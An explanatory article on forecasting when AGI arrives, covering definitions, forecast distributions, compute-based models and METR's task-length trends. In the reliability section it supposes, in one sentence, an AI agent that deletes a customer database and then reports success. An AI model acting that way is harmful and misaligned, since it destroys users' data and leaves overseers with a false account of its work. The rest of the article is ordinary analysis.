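# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and the argument that unreliability will delay it

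## What is being forecast when people predict AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, which is roughly all paid work that needs only thinking, a computer and a telephone. AI already outperforms people at some of this work. Forecasters try to predict when it will match skilled humans at nearly all of it, and they call such a prediction a timeline.

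Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake its makers, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The median expert gave 2050 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a standing panel. Some of this gap comes from disagreement about the technology. The rest arises because people use "AGI" to mean different events, or quote different points of a forecast as if they were the same.

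### The basic terms

The systems in question are models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. A company tunes these numbers on huge amounts of text until the model predicts the next word well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this tuning. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate it at about 3 × 10²³ operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for its successor GPT-4, nearly seventy times as many.

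Companies then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and the training makes the model more likely to do what it did in those attempts. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, explains that this works so well for programming because a computer can check the result on its own, quickly and as often as needed. The method is also wasteful. An attempt may run to hundreds of pages of reasoning, but 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", which doesn't show which page contained the mistake.

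An agent is a model inside software that lets it take actions, such as opening files and running programs. It reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes working for hours without a person prompting each one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. Most evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, but people disagree about what it shows about jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, for instance, contains realistic tasks from 44 professions, written by experienced practitioners. Wiblin credits OpenAI for the effort but objects that the tasks are well specified and self-contained, whereas a job also involves working out what the task is. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) goes further and calls the whole approach of building benchmarks to anticipate automation "fundamentally flawed".

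### How to read a forecast

A careful timeline forecast is a probability distribution. The forecaster spreads 100% over all the years in which AGI might arrive, leaving some for the possibility that it never does. A single date summarises that distribution, and there are several ways to choose one.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 18% | 30% |
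| 2028 | 14% | 44% |
| 2029 | 10% | 54% |
| 2030 | 8% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 80% |
| 2036–2050 | 12% | 92% |
| After 2050, or never | 8% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the date by which the cumulative probability passes 50%, falls in 2029. Both correctly describe the same beliefs. This forecaster also sees an 82% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027, and a 20% chance that it arrives after 2035 or never.

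The mode comes before the median because the distribution has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive earlier than the present, but it can be delayed indefinitely. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also attributed the tail to slower growth in the supply of computing power and human researchers in later years, which makes each remaining step take more calendar time. The forecast therefore tends to widen as the expected arrival of AGI moves later.

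*AI 2027* shows how easily readers confuse a forecast's median with its most likely year. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains that its dates roughly followed lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication in April 2025 that median had moved later, but 2027 was still the authors' most likely year, and they left the story as it was. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

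When the forecasts moved again, several newspapers reported the change by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030. That is three and a half years after the middle of 2027, but only about two and a half years after his earlier median. The forecasters conceded that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

Headlines can also mislead in the other direction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced in November that the intelligence explosion, a runaway speed-up in which AI improves AI, looked set for 2027 "after all". The post gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even at the top of that range, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will arrive later.

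Forecasts also carry conditions, which tend to drop out when people repeat them. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down; the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, describes them as conditional on progress "going as fast as is technically feasible". The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 has a different condition behind it. The median expert put an 80% chance on AGI arriving before 2100 at all, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply something like a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The date by which the overall chance reaches 50% would be in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply.)

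### Three definitions of the target

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for its panel as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same survey paraphrases this as beating "the top human performance", which is much harder. The panel forecast AGI's arrival somewhat indirectly, by predicting the year in which more than half of its own members will agree that such a system exists.

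The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes as at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Full automation of labour is the broadest target. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes surgeons and truck drivers, so it requires robots as well as software. The machines must be feasible but need not be in use.

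| Target | Standard to beat | Range of work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times human labour |
| TED-AI, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Top human experts (matching them is enough) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None in the wording |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every occupation, including physical ones | Cheaper than human workers |

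The choice among such targets can move a forecast date by decades, even when the forecasters come from the same group. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about full automation of labour, meaning the automation of every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

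That gap of nearly seventy years is very hard to defend as a considered view, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that does every task better should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues admit that they do not know what explains the gap, but the wording around the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which probably brought the hard cases to mind. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the cause, a survey date is hard to interpret without the exact question that produced it.

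Forecasts also differ because the milestones require different abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, but their median forecast for AGI, a system that can do everyone's desk work, was 2050.

Other forecasters see almost no gap there. In April 2025 Lifland placed AGI only a year after a superhuman programmer. The reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) puts it in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build whatever is still missing. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines dispute exactly this step, because they think later progress depends on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data from other fields of work. Forecasters therefore also disagree about how much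 the definition matters. For someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly, it matters little which milestone a forecast names, because all of them would arrive close together. A sceptic thinks the milestones may be decades apart, so a forecast of one is poor evidence about another.

None of the three definitions in the table states how often the system must succeed. The 90% in the Forecasting Research Institute's wording is the share of tasks on which the system must "outperform" a professional, not its success rate on each task. The system may be worse than the professional, or useless, at the remaining tenth. Even for the 90%, the wording leaves open whether a system qualifies if its typical work is better but its occasional failures are worse. The words "at least as good" in TED-AI are ambiguous in the same way, though top experts are seldom erratic and a generous reading would include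 their consistency in the standard. Full automation of labour comes closest to requiring reliability, because a machine that handles most operations very well but botches one in twenty does not do a surgeon's job better than a surgeon.

The AI Futures Project also uses milestones that account for reliability in a different way. Its Automated Coder arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition doesn't include a success rate either, but the company would have to deal with every bug the AI left behind, so its choice already takes errors into account.

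### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do, and researchers usually measure it as an average success rate over a set of tasks. Reliability covers how consistently the system succeeds when a task is repeated or slightly changed, whether it can predict its own failures, and how much damage those failures do. Two systems with the same capability score can be very different to work with because their reliability differs.

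Suppose a job consists of a hundred different tasks. System A always succeeds at the same eighty and always fails at the other twenty. System B can do any of the hundred, but has a one-in-five chance of failing on each attempt. On a benchmark that tries every task once, both systems score 80% on average.

If each system attempts every task ten times, System A succeeds all ten times on eighty tasks and fails all ten times on the other twenty. System B succeeds all ten times on only about eleven tasks, because its chance of ten successes in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. An employer who has learned where A fails can permanently hand over eighty tasks and keep people for the rest, but would have to keep checking B's work on every task. If checking costs the employer little, B is the better choice, because its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts at a task is 99.2%, while A still completes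 only eighty tasks with the same three attempts. To take over the whole job, A would need new abilities, whereas B would need to become reliable at tasks it can already do most of the time.

Real systems fail at some tasks every time and at others only some of the time. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. Among tasks where a model's overall success rate is 50%, it completes about a third every time, a third some of the time, and a third never. Retrying helps only with the tasks it completes some of the time.

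The average also leaves out how bad the failures are. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong gives the same zero to a system that returns a blank page and one that deletes the customer database and reports success.

Forecasters with short timelines, whose median date for AGI is within about five years, expect trends in AI capabilities to lead to AGI, with reliability improving along the way. Their critics argue that AI must succeed nearly every time to replace human work, that this consistency improves more slowly than average performance, and that AGI will therefore come later than the trends suggest.

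## Forecasting from computing power and better algorithms

In the oldest quantitative method, a forecaster estimates how many computing operations it would take to train AGI, then projects how many operations developers will be able to afford each year. The forecast is the first year in which developers can afford enough operations to train AGI.

Better algorithms complicate the count, because they let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters allow for this by using effective compute:

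effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

If a company performs 10²⁶ operations with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the reference date, its effective compute is 10²⁷ operations. The compute required for AGI must be measured in the same unit, as the number of operations AGI would take with the reference date's algorithms.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Effective compute is 10²⁷ today and grows tenfold a year, and AGI requires 10³⁰. Supply has to grow a thousandfold, which takes three tenfold steps and therefore three years. In general:

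years = log(requirement ÷ effective compute today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The table below starts from 10²⁷ each time and varies the other two numbers.

| Requirement | Growth of 3× a year | Growth of 10× a year | Growth of 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.7 years |
| 10³⁰ | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2.0 years |
| 10³³ | 12.6 years | 6 years | 4.1 years |
| 10³⁶ | 18.9 years | 9 years | 6.1 years |

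Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the compute requirement, a large error in the requirement shifts the date only slightly when growth is fast. Setting the requirement a thousand times too low makes the forecast about two years too early if effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, but more than six years too early if it grows threefold.

### Biological anchors

The computing power needed to train an AGI is hard to estimate because nobody has trained one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to set bounds on it by looking at human intelligence, the only general intelligence that already exists. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, was about "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

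Cotra's lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person needs about a billion seconds (some thirty years) to become a skilled adult, the total is 10²⁴ operations. Her highest anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. A third anchor uses the size of the human genome to set the number of adjustable values in the model. The other three assume a model that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and use the behaviour of existing neural networks to estimate how much training it would need. These three differ in how long the model must act before its performance can be judged, from seconds to years.

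She gave these three neural-network anchors 65% of the weight, the lifetime anchor 5%, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. The last 10% covered the chance that none of these amounts would be enough. Together with her projections of chip prices, algorithms and spending, these weights gave a median date of around 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that the amount of computation the brain does is a very poor guide to how much a machine built on other principles would need. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were still useful as rough bounds, even if they could not predict a specific year.

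GPT-4's training used about twenty times the bare lifetime figure of 10²⁴, and GPT-4 did not transform the world in Cotra's sense. The report's assumptions about supply were much too cautious. Cotra expected algorithms to take two to three years to double in efficiency, whereas *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which means it doubles in under five months. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that this was a lower bar. Cotra, who has since joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that her January forecasts for that year's software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

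Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the approach in 2023 with a "compute-centric" model. Cotra had projected supply as if AI had no effect on it. In Davidson's model, partly capable AI does a growing share of research and other work, which raises investment and speeds up progress in chips and algorithms. His central guess for the requirement was 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of the time. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

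Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, based his estimate of what AGI requires on AI models instead of brains. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size could bring AGI as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the strengths and weaknesses of models do not correspond to human ages. A model could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can, and also invent court cases for a legal brief. Later models have overcome several of the weaknesses Kannegieter listed, such as failing at five-digit arithmetic. The objection to comparing models with human ages still holds, because without a common scale nobody can tell how many more jumps AGI needs.

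### Growth in training compute

The evidence on the supply of computing power is much better. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and companies have disclosed little about their training since then, so the latest part of the trend is uncertain.

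Most of this growth comes from spending. The cost of a leading training run rises 3.5-fold a year, and the chip performance a dollar buys rises 1.49-fold. Together these multiply to 5.2, which accounts for the whole fivefold increase. Spending contributes about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so anyone who extends the compute trend is mostly forecasting investment.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and algorithmic efficiency

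To measure how much algorithms have improved, researchers need a scale on which they can compare models from different years. Single benchmarks don't last long enough, because models soon score close to 100% on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. In the version Ho and colleagues describe, every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

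expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score is 88% if α × (C − D) is 2, and 12% if it is −2. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both of those tests. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute.

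The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute by a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

They estimate k, which measures how much capability rises with extra compute, from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The remaining term, b, rises as algorithms improve. Raising b has the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(increase in b ÷ k), so capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

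On their original scale, k averages 0.168, and b rises by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold. This estimate is very uncertain. One Llama family gives fourfold a year and another gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, a sixfold gain in efficiency makes effective compute grow about thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes two years. It would take more than four years without better algorithms, and about fifteen months at the top of the range.

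These figures also imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises the ECI score by roughly nine points. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) appeared. That rate corresponds to effective compute growing a little over thirtyfold a year, which almost exactly matches the thirtyfold figure above. The match does not independently confirm that figure, because Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms whatever progress training compute does not explain.

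### Whether progress has sped up

Before reasoning models, the best ECI score rose by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. By the same conversion, that is about a 4.5-fold yearly increase in effective compute. Growth in training compute would explain all of that increase, which is hard to believe because developers were also finding better algorithms in 2023 and 2024. Probably either the conversion is unreliable outside the models from which Ho and colleagues derived it, or the leading models of those years departed from the average compute trend.

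The acceleration itself has better support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three measures: the ECI, METR's measure of task length, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers have not trained models much for that setting. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so models may not have improved as much at work that is harder to check.

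It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Extending the trend up to June gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval whose upper end is also about 174. The six-point difference equals about five months of progress, but it is only twice the size of Epoch AI's revision to GPT-6 Astra's score this autumn, from 166 to 169.

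A high score can also come from a larger increase in training compute than a company can keep repeating. In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have made its Mythos model unusually strong this way. That would bring later progress forward without changing the long-run rate.

METR found signs of something more lasting when it spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does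 not explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

### What a single number leaves out

Effective compute counts only the computation used in training. A reasoning model also uses computation each time it answers, and a company can often raise the model's score by letting it work longer. Two systems with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently. Performance also depends on the type of training, because a model learns different things from predicting text than from the same amount of reinforcement learning. A requirement of "10³⁰ operations" is incomplete unless the forecaster also states the kind of training assumed and how much computation each answer may use.

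The ECI has a similar weakness, because it reduces many abilities to one score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Still, in Ho and colleagues' data, a single number accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks with more than forty results.

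Effective compute predicts average benchmark scores well, but these scores do not capture reliability. A forecaster can therefore be right about the growth of effective compute and about the ECI, and still not know when AI could take over a job.

### Money, chips, power and data

Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely, and several limits may slow it between 2027 and 2030.

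For now, the leading AI companies can expand their computing power faster than the chip industry expands its output, because they use only part of that output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If two companies start with a 20% share and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their computing power can grow little faster than the world's.

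The industry itself would then have to grow fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculates that this would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. That investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Even if it only doubled each year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, which is plausible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

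Chip supply already grows more slowly than training compute. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Developers have made up part of the difference by training for longer, with the length of leading runs growing 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects longer runs to stop being worthwhile at about nine months, a length that leading runs will reach around 2027 on the current trend. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

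Training runs can still grow somewhat before then. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an assumed 40% of that speed, the site could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations in nine months. That is nearly thirty times the Grok 4 run, or about two years of growth at the current rate.

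The supply of electricity depends on construction and politics as well as money. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so developers have to secure sites and electricity for 2028 now. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that thirteen states account for 70% of the capacity planned in the United States for 2028. Before November's elections, nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres.

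Developers may also run short of text. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. A shortage would matter less for mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own attempts instead of from human text. Reinforcement learning helps less with expertise that people never wrote down and no program can check, which Kannegieter considered the harder part of the data problem.

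None of these limits would stop progress. As Epoch AI points out, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years even if investment stayed flat. Chips would also continue to improve, and researchers could still train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI's pages differ somewhat in tone. *Trends in AI* projects that compute and cost will keep growing through 2030, while the newsletter calls the scaling of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

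A slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AGI more if AGI requires more compute. Suppose effective compute starts at 10²⁷ operations and grows thirtyfold a year until the end of 2028. Spending then levels off, so training compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year. Algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If AGI requires 10³⁰ operations, the slowdown hardly matters, because effective compute has nearly reached that level before it begins. If AGI requires 10³⁶, it arrives after a little over eight years instead of six. The wait grows to about eleven years if algorithmic gains also fall to threefold a year, as they might if researchers had less computing power for experiments. Limits that take effect around 2028 would therefore barely change the shortest forecasts but could add several years to the longer ones.

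## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can finish

In March 2025 METR proposed scoring models by the length of the tasks they can finish. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's score is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. This scale is easier to interpret than the ECI, because an employer cannot tell from an ECI score of 174 which work a model could take over. Forecasters extend the trend in task length until it reaches the months or years that people need for large projects.

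### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick which of four files contains a program. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a thirtyfold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Software scores every task.

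METR measured how long the tasks take by paying professionals to do them. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives unusually slow times less weight than an ordinary average would. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so researchers estimated those.

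Each model, working as an agent, then attempted each task about eight times. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, success meant reaching a threshold based on human performance. It then fitted a curve for each model:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h50)^b)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number h50 is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h50, the formula gives one half. The steepness b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each time t doubles, the odds of success fall by a factor of 2^b. Setting p(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

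h80 = h50 / 4^(1/b)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a steepness, b, of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can keep working. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new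 problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

### From two seconds to a working week

The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over that period, the longest 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

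They also read through some of the failures to see what had changed. Of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a reasoning model from 2024, were of this kind. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, although o1 was failing at harder tasks.

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) therefore enlarged the set to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Ten months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update also included more open-ended tasks and some that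 call for judgement, and models did worse on these.

The table below shows how horizons have grown since o3. tdo quotes the 80% figures, and Cotra gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 80% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, later tasks |
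|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 20 minutes | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.4 hours | 20 minutes | 1.7 hours (1.0–2.8) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | – | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | about 40 hours |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks, though the model was the same. A single horizon is therefore a rough figure. The intervals are so wide that Opus 4.6's horizon might be barely longer than Opus 4.5's or more than ten times as long.

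### Whether the doubling time has shortened

Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend and suggested that progress had sped up in 2024. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of tasks AI can finish was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. Later estimates of the doubling time are even shorter, but they depend on the tasks and starting year used.

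| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old scores for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The common claim that horizons double every four months comes from the 131-day figure. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for the November 2026 update. At that rate horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month rate.

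Part of the change between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks. On the new set, two early versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and recent models scored higher, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The time scale may also distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A small improvement can therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement. The best models moved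 through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years probably came from the scale.

Growth did not slow once models passed 30 minutes, as it should have if the easy stretch explained all of the faster growth. Between METR's results for o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 12, or one doubling every four months. The faster rate therefore looks real, although the wide interval around Opus 4.6's result leaves room for doubt.

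Forecasters disagreed about whether the faster pace would last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to the January figures, attributed it to companies shifting computing power to reinforcement learning. It expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable fraction of their computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. The 3.6-month figure reported in November shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

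### From a trend to a date

To turn the trend into a forecast, a forecaster chooses a horizon that would stand for AGI or for automated AI research, counts the doublings needed to get there, and multiplies by the doubling time:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose AI can automate research once it has a 50% chance of completing a project that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. In autumn 2026, the best AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 40 hours. That length has to grow fiftyfold, which takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take 20 months, so the forecast is the middle of 2028.

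The next table repeats the calculation for other targets and doubling times, always starting from 40 hours.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 0.6 years | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |
| Ten years | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 5.2 years |
| A hundred years | 3.7 years | 4.4 years | 7.2 years |

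The target task length is the weakest part of the method. The definition of AGI doesn't specify one, and very few people have ever completed a task that took them ten years. But as with the compute requirement, even a very bad choice has a limited effect. Raising the target from one year to a hundred delays the forecast date by two years at the fastest rate in the table and by almost four at the slowest.

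Forecasts made this way have so far underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. Kwa and colleagues expected it to pass one month somewhere between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extrapolating from current models at even the slowest rate in the table gives the end of 2027. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a best horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by November the best models were at roughly 40.

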